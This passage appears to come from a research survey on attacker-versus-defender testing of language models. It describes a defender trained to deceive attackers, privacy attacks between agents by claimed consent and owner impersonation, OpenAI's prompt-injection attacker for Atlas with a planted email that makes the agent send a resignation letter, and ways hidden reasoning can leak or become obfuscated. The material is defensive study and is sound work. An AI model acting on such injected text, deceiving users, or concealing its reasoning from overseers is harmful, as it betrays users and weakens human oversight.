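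The attacker is a Gemini 3 Flash model with written instructions. It keeps a private trust score that starts at 5, lowers the score when an answer is evasive or contradicts information it already has, and ends the conversation if the score reaches zero. It can also stop when it concludes that it has the answer. The defender wins only if the attacker stops for this second reason, with a wrong answer and without having obtained any new true information. Conversations last at most 15 turns.

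Before each reply, the defender writes a private estimate of what the attacker believes. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to work out what others believe. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning, giving it one point for fooling the attacker and one for correctly estimating what the attacker had known at the start. They used 225 scenarios for training and 75 for testing, with two test conversations per scenario.

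The table shows, in per cent, how often each defender fooled the attacker and how often it correctly estimated the attacker's starting knowledge. The column for attackers that knew nothing is calculated from the paper's other figures, which imply that 96 of the 150 test conversations had an attacker with some knowledge.

| Defender | Attacker knew nothing | Attacker knew something | All | Correct estimates |
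|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, told to refuse | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Qwen3-14B, told to mislead | 96 | 4.2 | 37.3 | – |
| Qwen3-14B, told to estimate beliefs and mislead | 77 | 13.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| The same, trained to fool | 69 | 34.4 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| The same, trained to estimate | 49 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 53.3 |
| The same, trained on both | 67 | 42.4 | 51.3 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4, told to estimate beliefs and mislead | 94 | 26.7 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
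| Gemini 3 Pro, told to estimate beliefs and mislead | 99 | 34.4 | 57.8 | 48.9 |

A simple lie almost always fooled an attacker that knew nothing, but it almost never fooled one that knew even Diana's division. Every other defender that lied also did worse against attackers with some knowledge.

Training Qwen3-14B on both rewards raised its success rate against knowledgeable attackers from 13.2% to 42.4%, higher than that of two much larger models. Gemini 3 Pro still had a higher success rate over all scenarios. The training also made the defender somewhat worse against attackers that knew nothing, probably because the trained defenders asked more questions. Questions help the defender learn what the attacker knows, but they reduce trust, and they are unnecessary when the attacker would have believed the first lie. When Xiao and colleagues trained a defender for longer on the estimation reward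 alone, it came to ask questions every time, and its overall success rate fell to 26.0%.

Each reward alone improved both abilities, and the same happened with a second model, Ministral-3-14B. Using both rewards gave the highest averages, but against knowledgeable attackers the lead over training on estimation alone was under two points, which is within the variation between training runs.

In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues told the defender what the attacker knew. The untrained Qwen3-14B's success rate against knowledgeable attackers rose from 16.7% to 59.4%, well above any result from training. Gemini 3 Pro's overall success rate rose from 58.7% to 99.3%. So both models could lie convincingly, and their main problem was not knowing what the attacker knew.

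Xiao and colleagues also gave the attacker hints about the tactics a defender might use. Against these attackers, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 26.7% to 6.2% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 34.4% to 24.0%. The defender trained on both rewards barely changed, at 40.6%, and the one trained only to fool the attacker rose to 40.6%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell further, to 20.8%, when the attacker also bluffed about what it knew. Xiao and colleagues conclude that stronger attackers consistently reduce success, but their figures are mixed. Each rate comes from 96 conversations, so a difference of five points could easily be chance.

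In this game, the attacker's knowledge and instructions mattered more than its general ability. The untrained Qwen3-14B defender fooled GPT-5.4, the more capable attacker, 50.7% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash 36.0% of the time.

These rates do not measure how well the defender kept the secret. A defender that refuses every question may reveal nothing, but it scores close to zero because it never fools the attacker. The test also assumes that every user is an attacker. Xiao and colleagues suggest switching such a defender on only after a filter has flagged the user, so the filter would have to infer the user's intent. A harmless user flagged by mistake would then receive convincing false answers.

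### Agents that hold other people's data

Other researchers have simulated one AI agent trying to extract private data from another. These agents are models that act for a user, for example by reading email and sending messages. The defending agent holds information about a person and cannot refuse every request, because its task usually requires it to share some of that information.

Agents can leak personal data even without an attacker. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) ran conversations between two agents on everyday tasks such as negotiating with a landlord. Each agent had access only to its own user's personal details. Depending on the model, only 0.8% to 4.7% of inappropriate details leaked on average, but the rate was up to three times higher over six turns than over one. A detail counts as leaked if it appears anywhere in the conversation, so extra turns can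 only raise the rate. If the chance of a leak had been the same in every turn, the rate would have risen almost sixfold over six turns, which suggests that the later turns leaked less than the first.

The models that leaked least also shared less of what the task required. The least leaky model shared 24.5% of the necessary details, and the leakiest shared 45.6%. A low leak rate can therefore mean that an agent shares little overall, just as a low attack success rate can mean that a chatbot refuses too much.

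An attacker can exploit this by giving a plausible reason for each request. In *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), a user's assistant plans a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with an outside agent that may be malicious and can act only through the conversation. The agent might ask for details of family visits, supposedly to find a house with a suitable guest room. The assistant should say that the family needs room for guests, but not who visits, how often or from where. Across seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between 37% and 88% of the 611 privacy attacks succeeded. Even an honest agent doesn't need some of these details, so the assistant would have to do more than infer that the other agent is malicious.

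Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, develop attacks and defences in response to each other without changing the agents' weights. One agent receives private data from its owner, and a second agent tries to get that data by email or another messaging application. A language model reads records of these exchanges and rewrites the attacker's instructions to extract more data, then rewrites the defender's instructions to stop the new attacks.

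Zhang and Yang score leaks from 0%, if nothing leaks, to 100%, if everything leaks in the defender's first action. In five scenarios chosen because little leaked at first, direct requests scored 3.4%. The search then found that the attacker could claim the owner's consent and invent urgency, which raised the score to 76.0%. A new rule requiring explicit confirmation from the owner cut it to 2.5%. The attacker then impersonated the owner, and the score rose to 42.2%. New instructions for the defender to verify the sender's identity and contact the owner if necessary lowered it to 7.1%. On 100 new scenarios, adapted versions of the impersonation attack scored 32.4% before this last change and 4.9% after it.

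The defender could not observe one part of the game's state, whether the owner had really agreed, and the attacker exploited that. Reading the conversation more carefully would not necessarily settle the question, since the attacker wrote the evidence. The final defence can get its answer from outside the conversation. The impersonation was crude, because the messages came from the attacker's own account, and Zhang and Yang say it would never work on a person. It still succeeded in three of five trials with a real browser agent and email account.

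The attacks worked best on the defender they were developed against. The impersonation attack scored 42.2% on GPT-4.1-mini but 17.1% on GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model with the same defensive instructions. An attacker that can practise on a copy of the defender therefore has an advantage, even if it never sees the weights.

*Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, a follow-up by Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also measured whether the defender shared what it should. It compared a fixed privacy instruction, a guard model that blocks improper messages, and an instructor model that reads incoming messages and advises the defender before it acts. The table gives the percentages of private items withheld and shareable items shared, first against ordinary attackers and then against attackers whose strategies came from a search like Zhang and Yang's.

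| Defence | Kept, ordinary attacker | Shared, ordinary attacker | Kept, searched attacker | Shared, searched attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 81.2 | 8.8 | 94.9 |
| Fixed instruction | 48.1 | 73.1 | 11.8 | 94.1 |
| Guard | 47.0 | 82.0 | 19.6 | 89.8 |
| Instructor | 75.9 | 86.9 | 38.1 | 89.8 |

The guard could see the conversation but sometimes wrongly inferred that passing on the private data was acceptable, because the owner's message containing it had not been blocked. The instructor did better, but it too lost half its protection against the searched attacks, which Wen and colleagues had developed against one version of it.

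They then trained the instructor on the conversations in which it had failed. They cut each conversation off just before the first leak, had the instructor write new advice, and rewarded the instructor according to what the defender did next. Against the searched attacks, the defender withheld 79.5% of private items, up from 32.3%. In scenarios outside the training set, it withheld 94.2% of private items and shared 80.6% of the shareable ones.

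## Is an attacker who sees only the public conversation realistic?

The usual assumption that an attacker sees only the defender's replies is realistic for ordinary chatbot users, but some attackers have or gain more access. Developers testing their own models can also give the attacker more access than any outsider would have, and sometimes have good reason to.

### Private reasoning and public answers

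Self-RedTeam, the self-play method of Liu and colleagues, applies the restriction in training. In each role, the model writes private reasoning followed by a public answer. The attacker starts from a simple request, works out in its reasoning how to disguise it, and gives the disguised version as its answer. The defender receives only that answer, reasons in private and replies.

In one example, the starting request was about exploiting people in need. In its reasoning, the attacker planned to add detail to get around the defender's safeguards, and its public message asked for a fake recruitment site to defraud people who had lost their jobs. The defender noted in its reasoning that real recruitment sites don't ask applicants to invest money. It would not have had to work this out if it had seen the attacker's reasoning, where the purpose was written down.

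The judge labels only the public text, marking whether the message is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The model earns a reward for keeping its reasoning in the required format, but the content of the reasoning has no effect on the score. Training still changes the reasoning because the update covers everything the model wrote, so reasoning that leads to winning answers becomes more likely.

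Because each game lasts only one turn, the attacker finishes writing before the defender starts to reason. Hiding the defender's reasoning therefore doesn't disadvantage the attacker within a game, and the attacker's own reasoning is the only hidden text that could change the outcome. In a longer conversation, an attacker who saw the defender's reasoning could learn why its first message was refused before writing its second.

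### Reasons to keep the reasoning hidden

Most attackers will only ever see the public conversation. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which presents a jailbreak defence, assumes an attacker who can send any text and see the final outcome, but has no access to the workings of the model or its filters. *AISA* (2026), which presents another defence, also assumes that the attacker doesn't know what defences are in place. According to that paper, attackers most commonly write their own prompts or copy ready-made ones from online forums, which also takes the least effort.

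A model trained with access to hidden text may also come to depend on it. A defender that could read the attacker's plans would learn to look for them and then do badly against real users, whose plans it can't read. Similarly, if an attacker can always read in the defender's reasoning which word caused a refusal, it can learn to replace that word without learning to infer the cause from the refusal. It might then do badly against a product that shows only answers, and its low success rate would make the product look safer than it is.

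Showing the attacker the defender's reasoning during co-training could also make that reasoning less informative, because the defender would do better when its reasoning contained nothing the attacker could use. Developers who read the reasoning to check on the model would then learn less from it. Anthropic raised a similar concern that models might think less predictably or deliberately hide some thoughts if they learn during training that their thoughts will be displayed. It called this concern much more speculative than the risk of jailbreaks.

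### How hidden text gets out

Anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, which is part of the output. Liu and colleagues trained five models, all from the open Llama and Qwen families. This creates a second problem, because their judge never examines the reasoning. A defender could write harmful instructions in its reasoning, refuse in its answer and still count as safe, even though anyone running the model would have the instructions.

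Companies sometimes show a model's reasoning deliberately. Anthropic made it visible to users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, partly because people generally trust an answer more when they can follow how the model reached it. The company acknowledged that malicious users might study the reasoning to plan better jailbreaks, and said it would reconsider whether to show it in future models. Hiding the reasoning doesn't guarantee that it stays private, since an August 2026 paper reported recovering hidden reasoning from commercial models.

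An attacker who starts with access only to a model's replies can extract its hidden instructions during the attack. *GuardNet* (2025) describes an earlier attack, PLeak, that does this using only messages, and calls such disclosure a serious threat because the instructions often contain the rules the model is supposed to follow.

Some information useful to an attacker is public. *DecipherGuard* (2025) notes that technical documentation, or just knowing which model a product uses, can help an attacker analyse the model's common failures. An attacker can also practise on a similar model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, allows this even for attackers without access to the defender's weights. Attacks developed this way may not transfer fully to the defender, as with Zhang and Yang's impersonation attack, but the attacker can practise without limit and without alerting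 the company.

### Giving the attacker more on purpose

Text hidden from the public conversation can help an attacker find an attack that then works without access to that text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that reads pages and acts for the user. The attacks are prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page or email for the agent to read.

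OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that can test its drafts before choosing a final version. The attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the defending agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the draft and test it again, several times if necessary. Users don't see this reasoning, and OpenAI expects the extra access to help its attacker stay ahead of outsiders. It published no comparison of success rates with and without the reasoning, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

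The finished attack is ordinary text that an outsider could send without seeing the agent's reasoning. In OpenAI's demonstration, it was a planted email that caused the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. So even if the attacker model has come to depend on hidden text, the attacks it finds are still real, and OpenAI could use them to train the defender.

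OpenAI has also given outside testers unusual access. For tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, it let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, use unreleased versions of the safeguards, as well as models with some protections removed. To help the testers find weaknesses more efficiently, OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for safety. It also switched off some protections during testing so that the testers could examine others separately. If a filter blocks every attack, for example, testers can't learn how the model would respond to an attack that got past it.

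OpenAI gave several other organisations direct access to its models' reasoning, which let them look for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming or scheming. Those tests concern the model's own behaviour, so they don't show how much the reasoning would help a jailbreaker.

### Should a defence stay safe when its design is known?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key, which users can easily change, should have to stay secret. Many people handle a cipher system, so its design will probably become known, and replacing the design takes far longer than replacing a key.

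The principle fits filter rules and hidden instructions well because they are usually the same for many users and anyone can probe them through the chat window. If they work only while secret, attackers could defeat them everywhere after one published leak. By this standard, developers should test a defence against someone who has read its full description.

Many defences have not been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) presents a defence that uses a rule to transform each message before the model receives it. The paper distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the defence, attackers who know a defence of this kind is active, and attackers who know the exact rule and can design messages around it. Its experiments use fixed attacks, which directly measure robustness only against the unaware attacker, and the paper is clear that it claims no robustness against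 one who knows the rule. Kerckhoffs's principle requires a defence to hold against an attacker who knows the rule, and the experiments do not test this.

Some defences lose little effectiveness when attackers learn their design. In Zhang and Yang's simulations, for example, the defender may check with the data's owner, and an attacker who knows this still can't answer for the owner.

The comparison with ciphers fails because a chatbot has no key. The intended reader of an encrypted message has a secret that the enemy lacks, but a chatbot's defender has to tell harmless users from malicious ones by what they write. Cryptographers can also calculate how hard a key is to guess. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and in a good cipher a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one. Nobody can count the wordings that would get past a defender, and a refusal often gives the attacker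 a hint about which wording would work.

Model weights fit the principle worst. The safety of a closed model depends partly on keeping its weights secret, like a key, but they are the same for every user and very expensive to replace. Someone who obtains the weights can also retrain a copy until it stops refusing, whereas someone who learns how a cipher works still lacks the key. Requiring a defender to stay safe with public weights would probably rule out every current open model. Even *SoK* doesn't require this. Its strongest attacker can read the weights and use them to design messages, but the survey doesn't assume that the attacker can retrain the model.

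For a closed model, a sensible version of the principle would assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except the weights. Private reasoning is a borderline case. Like a fresh key, it is new in each conversation, but it may leak before the conversation ends. A developer could run the same attacks with the reasoning hidden and then revealed to the attacker. If the attacks succeed much more often when it is revealed, the defence depends on reasoning that may not stay secret.

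### What happened when the reasoning was removed

In the first version of their paper, from 2025, Liu and colleagues compared self-play in which the model reasons privately with self-play in which it doesn't reason at all. This comparison doesn't show what happens when the attacker can see the reasoning. With private reasoning, 53.6% of adversarial harmful prompts succeeded, and the defender answered 91.8% of adversarial harmless prompts, which are innocent requests that resemble attacks. Without reasoning, those figures fell to 6.2% and 47.0%.

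These figures come from a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusal training had been undone. The paper's ICML 2026 version includes them and gives the same comparison for four other models. Each figure in the table is a percentage of single messages. Before self-play, between 67.5% and 99.1% of the harmful prompts succeeded, and every model answered more than 98% of the harmless ones.

| Defender | Attacks succeeded, no reasoning | Attacks succeeded, private reasoning | Harmless answered, no reasoning | Harmless answered, private reasoning |
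|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6 | 51.0 | 89.2 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 31.8 | 95.2 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.8 | 27.2 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 14.0 | 52.8 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 6.2 | 53.6 | 47.0 | 91.8 |

On the two Llama models, defenders trained without reasoning refused about half of the harmless requests. Adding reasoning largely corrected this, but more attacks succeeded. Reasoning made little difference on the two larger Qwen models, so the large effect in the first version doesn't hold for models in general. Liu and colleagues conclude that private reasoning is critical for the Llama models, citing a rise from 52.8% to 93.6% in harmless requests answered by the ordinary Llama model. But the model that reached 93.6% had also received extra training on helpful replies. When reasoning was the only difference, the figure was 85.2%.

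The comparison removes reasoning from both players altogether, so it doesn't measure the effect of hiding it. Without reasoning, the attacker wrote less varied attacks, and practising on this narrower range may be part of why the defender became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Measuring the effect of hiding would require a third version, in which both players reason and each can read the other's reasoning. Liu and colleagues did not include one. Testing the effect of hiding the defender's reasoning would also require games of more than one turn, so that the attacker could use what it read.

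### Known attacks are a separate restriction

A test can also limit the attacker to attacks that are already public. The experiments in *AlcaTRAz* do this and also limit what the attacker sees, but either limit can apply without the other. For example, someone who sees only replies can still invent a new attack.

Liu and colleagues used both fixed and adaptive attacks. One fixed test used 1,500 messages that the developers of HarmBench had generated earlier, by 15 methods, against 22 older models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, so none were written for the new defender. After self-play, 6.4% of them succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B, about half as many as before. In an adaptive multi-turn test, X-Teaming achieved 33 of 50 objectives after self-play, down from 38, a difference that could easily be chance.

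The two success rates are not directly comparable. Different judges scored the two sets of results, and X-Teaming had ten plans for each objective and three turns for each plan, while each fixed message had one try. Some of the gap therefore comes from the extra tries. Still, a developer who looked only at the fixed messages would judge the defender much more favourably.

X-Teaming is a published method, so even this test is weak evidence of how a defender would handle attacks that nobody has thought of. OpenAI reports that its attacker for Atlas found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. A test of known attacks would have missed them. The result concerns prompt injection against a browser agent, but tests of known jailbreaks have the same limit. A defender may also have seen well-known attacks during training and learned to recognise their wording.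 Known attacks are still worth testing, since an old jailbreak worked on the recent model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but success against them only shows that the defender resists those attacks.

### Matching the restrictions to the purpose

To estimate ordinary misuse, testers should give the attacker only what the product shows its users. If the attacker could also read the defender's hidden reasoning, the test would overestimate how often ordinary users succeed. The test should include both known attacks, because many people will copy them, and prompts that ordinary users write themselves. The collection needs regular updating because ordinary users can copy a new attack as soon as somebody posts it on a forum.

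To find the worst case, testers need access to the defender's instructions, filter rules and reasoning, and enough freedom to invent new attacks. For an open model, they also need the weights and permission to retrain it. If skilled testers with this much access fail, an outsider with less is also likely to fail, though the testers may have missed something. If the testers succeed, they should check that the finished attack also works through the public product. If it does, an outsider could carry it out, but the check doesn't show how long an outsider would need to discover it.

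During training, the defender should never see the attacker's reasoning, because no real attacker will supply it. The attacker can use the defender's reasoning to find attacks faster, as OpenAI's attacker does. If it does, developers should train the defender on the finished messages and avoid rewarding it for reasoning that is hard to read. If they also want to use the attacker model to estimate what outsiders can do, they should train a separate copy that sees only the defender's public replies.

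## Does self-play between attacker and defender guarantee safety?

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender will reply safely to any message. The proof applies to an idealised game, and training a real model doesn't meet its conditions. In one test of the five defenders they trained, 21% to 54% of the attacks still succeeded.

In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains, the other loses. A penalty kick in football is nearly zero-sum. Suppose the kicker always scores if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and never scores otherwise. If the kicker favours the left, the goalkeeper does best by diving left every time. But if both pick a side by tossing a coin, neither can improve their chances by changing only their own strategy. A pair of strategies with this property is called a *Nash equilibrium*.

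### One round of Self-RedTeam

Each round starts with a seed, a plain request from WildJailbreak, which is a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seeds, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrites half of the seeds, disguising the harmful ones and making the harmless ones look like jailbreaks. The defender answers these rewrites and also the remaining seeds, which are left unchanged so that it trains on plain requests too.

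The WildGuard classifier then labels whether the message is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gets a reward of *H* for a harmless reply and −*H* for a harmful one. It also gets *F* for refusing a harmful message or answering a harmless one, and −*F* for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

| Message | Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
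|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | *H* + *F* | −*H* − *F* |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | *H* − *F* | *F* − *H* |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −*H* − *F* | *H* + *F* |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | *H* + *F* | −*H* − *F* |
| Harmless | Refusal | *H* − *F* | *F* − *H* |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | *F* − *H* | *H* − *F* |

Two smaller rewards are not part of this zero-sum exchange. Both roles receive one for following the required format, and the attacker receives the other if its rewritten message stays harmful when the seed was harmful, or harmless when the seed was harmless.

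Finally, one update changes the weights that both roles share. Liu and colleagues found it particularly important to compare each reward only with others earned in the same role. The next round uses the updated model, so the attacker always faces the newest defender. The researchers stopped training after 200 updates, which took two to four hours on four graphics processors.

### The theorem and its proof

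The theorem concerns a simpler game with one score, *S*, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe reply scores between 0 and 1, depending on how useful it is. A refusal is safe but useless, so it always scores 0. Let *V* be the average score at a Nash equilibrium, and let π_D* be the defender's strategy there. According to the theorem, every message *p* then satisfies

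$$S(p,\; \pi_D^*(p)) \ge 0.$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0. At an equilibrium it cannot gain by switching to another strategy, so *V* is at least 0.
2. Suppose that some message scored below 0. The attacker could send that message every time and push the average below 0, and therefore below *V*.
3. At an equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching either, so no such message exists.

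The message in step 2 can be one that the attacker never sends at equilibrium. Unlike any test, the theorem therefore covers attacks that nobody has tried.

### Unsafe replies and needless refusals at an equilibrium

A language model's replies to the same message vary, so the message's score is an average, which can be above 0 even when some replies are unsafe. Suppose nine in ten replies to a message are safe and score 0.5, and the tenth is unsafe and scores −1. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. An attacker that can lower the average to 0 with other messages has no reason to send this one, so the equilibrium still holds. But a person who sent it ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

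In general, if the safe replies to a message score *u*, the theorem allows a share of unsafe replies up to *u*/(1 + *u*), which is half when *u* = 1. It allows none if no safe reply to the message can score above 0. The gap therefore matters most for questions that have both a useful safe answer and a dangerous one. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by assuming that the defender has one fixed reply to each message. Their safety tests also had the model choose the most likely text every time, so they could easily miss an unsafe reply that appears one time in ten.

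*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) raises a different objection: a defender that refuses everything can also be part of an equilibrium. If an attacker sends only messages to which no safe reply scores above 0, the defender cannot do better than refuse them all. The attacker cannot push a refusing defender below 0, so neither gains by changing. An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and answers all others well, forms an equilibrium with the same attacker and also scores 0. The two defenders differ only on messages this attacker never sends, which include nearly everything ordinary users ask.

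Both objections depend on the simplified scoring, in which a refusal is worth 0 whatever the message. Under the stricter rewards in the table, a perfect defender would earn *H* + *F* on every message. If a defender earned less than that on average for some message, the attacker would have a reason to switch to that message. At an equilibrium between unrestricted players, the defender would therefore have to refuse every harmful message and answer every harmless one. Refusing everything would fail because the attacker would send harmless messages, for which a refusal earns only *H* − *F*, and the defender would then gain by answering them. The game that Liu and colleagues trained on therefore has a better equilibrium than their theorem describes, though training may not come close to it.

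### Does training meet the theorem's conditions?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. Two players who keep adapting to each other may never settle. If a goalkeeper always dives to where the last kick went, and the kicker always aims away from the last dive, both will keep changing sides. Self-RedTeam also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, so neither role can freely adopt its best strategy.

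By the end of training, nearly 100% of the defender's replies in self-play were harmless. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training had moved towards the safe equilibrium. But the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, which they kept for testing, still succeeded against the trained defenders 21.4% to 53.9% of the time. At an equilibrium with a reliable judge and an attacker able to send any prompt, these rates should be close to zero. The defender may have done well in self-play simply because its attacker was weak.

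The proof also requires an attacker that can switch to any message. The real attacker rewrites the seeds it is given, in language its model already tends to produce. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each of two trained attackers into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story, for 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker used no tactic more than 29.8% of the time, so playing against a changing defender did make its attacks more varied, but five of the 35 tactics still made up 99% of them.

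An appendix to the ICML version narrows the claim. It treats the smaller rewards, such as the one for format, as limits on which strategies the players may use. The theorem then covers only attackers that stay within those limits, which attackers outside the training setup have no reason to do.

In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the judge. If WildGuard misses some kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for providing it. To check that the defender had not just learned WildGuard's quirks, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, but still scored it with WildGuard. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 44.1% of the time, compared with 48.9% when WildGuard was also the training judge. If the earlier gains had come from WildGuard's quirks, the new defender should have done worse. This is good evidence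 that the gains are real, but it doesn't rule out harms that both judges miss.

### From one message to a conversation

The proof can be extended to conversations. The attacker would choose a plan for what to write after each possible reply, and a conversation would score −1 if any reply in it was unsafe. A defender that refused at every turn would still score 0, and an attacker that had a plan scoring below 0 would still switch to it, so the same three steps apply. The extension depends on this scoring rule, because if the scores of separate turns were added together, several helpful replies could make up for a harmful one.

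But this extended theorem applies to an equilibrium of the conversation game. A defender at an equilibrium of the single-message game has never had to respond to a conversation that includes its own earlier replies, and the theorem guarantees nothing about how it would do so. Liu and colleagues trained only on the single-message game in both versions of their work.

The tests suggest that the training only partly carries over to conversations. The success rate of PAIR, a single-message attack, fell by about half on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B and by 39% on Qwen2.5-7B. The number of objectives on which X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, succeeded fell from 44 to 31 out of 50 on the 3B model, but only from 44 to 40 on the 7B model. The drop on the 14B model was similarly small. X-Teaming uses ten plans per objective, which may explain part of the difference between the two attacks.

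### Self-play against fixed prompts

To measure what the live attacker adds, Liu and colleagues also trained defenders by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. In the first version of the paper, they report that for the Llama model whose refusal training had been undone, adversarial WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 24.0% of the time after self-play and 43.2% after training on fixed prompts. The self-play defender also answered fewer of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks (80.6% against 89.4%), so some of its advantage may come from refusing more often.

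The ICML version has the same figures for that model and adds four other models, on which the advantage is smaller. The table gives percentages of single messages.

| Defender | WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, fixed | WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, self-play | HarmBench attacks succeeded, fixed | HarmBench attacks succeeded, self-play | Harmless answered, fixed | Harmless answered, self-play |
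|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 | 53.9 | 19.3 | 17.8 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 48.9 | 15.9 | 16.1 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 | 37.2 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 21.4 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 43.2 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 22.1 | 89.4 | 80.6 |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak with all five models, and over-refusal rose only slightly except on the last model. On HarmBench the two methods were nearly equal, with self-play slightly worse on two models. Self-play was also slightly worse on four of the five models against DAN, a set of jailbreaks that ask the defender to play a character without rules. The clearest gains were therefore on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds, though self-play also did better with all five models on WildGuardTest, another set of adversarial prompts.

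The comparison has a more serious weakness, because the paper's description of its data suggests that the fixed prompts were the plain, undisguised WildJailbreak requests. If so, only the self-play defender practised on disguised attacks, and the results don't show whether the attacker needed to adapt during training. A defender trained on a fixed collection of disguised attacks might have done as well.

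All the defenders in the table also learned from 30,000 examples of the original model's own helpful replies. Without these examples, self-play made the models worse at following ordinary instructions. Qwen2.5-14B's answers beat GPT-4o's 36.9% of the time before training, 21.0% after self-play alone, and 38.1% after self-play with the examples. But the examples also reduced the safety gain. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 27.2% of the time without them and 37.2% with them.

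In the conference abstract, Liu and colleagues report safety improvements of "up to 95%". This figure seems to refer to plain harmful requests, where the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On the adversarial WildJailbreak prompts, the same model's rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. That 68% reduction was the largest among the four models that still had their refusal training.

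### Two roles in one set of weights

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that sharing weights weakens the attacker. With *p* for the attacker's message, *r* for the reply and *S* for the defender's score, the combined update from one game points in the direction

$$S(p, r)\,\big[\,\nabla \log \pi(r \mid p) \;-\; \nabla \log \pi(p)\,\big].$$

One ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make the reply more probable, and the other is the change that would make the attack more probable. When the defender does well, *S* is positive, and the update makes the reply more probable and the attack less probable. When the attack succeeds, *S* is negative, and the update does the opposite.

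When one model plays both attacker and defender, both rewards change the same weights, whereas two separate models would each have their own. Suppose the defender's reward would raise one weight by 2 and the attacker's would lower it by 3. The weight falls by 1, which is the wrong direction for the defender. La Malfa and colleagues expect such a model to settle into a compromise, which they call *self-consistency*, where it writes attacks it can already resist.

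The formula shows that interference can happen, but not how much happens in practice. It also leaves out the instructions, which differ between the attacker and the defender. A large model can learn to behave differently under different instructions, and to the extent that it does, the two changes will affect different parts of its behaviour.

When the attacker and defender share weights, training the defender to refuse may also make the attacker refuse. Liu and colleagues found that the attacker based on Llama-3.1-8B refused 25.3% of the time when asked to rewrite a seed. One saved version even refused to rewrite a harmless question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge. The Qwen attackers refused at most 0.11% of the time, so sharing weights doesn't always have this effect. Llama's refusals may come from its earlier safety training, but that is a less convincing explanation for the Llama model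 with its refusals removed, whose attacker still refused 7.2% of the time. This model rarely refused anything before self-play, so it probably learned to refuse as a defender and then also refused as an attacker.

### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues propose a remedy called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS). Both roles share a base model whose weights stay frozen, and each role has its own trainable *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers that changes the model's behaviour when switched on. Training the defender's adapter leaves the attacker's unchanged, so the roles can influence each other only through the messages they exchange.

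The adapters use a common method called LoRA. A language model stores its weights in large grids of numbers, and LoRA adds to a grid the product of two much thinner ones. For example, a 4,000 by 4,000 grid holds 16 million numbers, but the two thin grids could be 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000, which hold 128,000 in total. The adapters in ABS add between 0.9% and 3.3% to the size of the model, depending on the settings. They are less stable to train, though, and in some runs the model's output degenerated into strings of exclamation marks.

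ABS uses the same rewards as Self-RedTeam, so it removes the interference but does nothing to change which equilibria are possible.

La Malfa and colleagues compared the two methods on three Qwen2.5 models. The table gives percentages of single messages. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that look unsafe.

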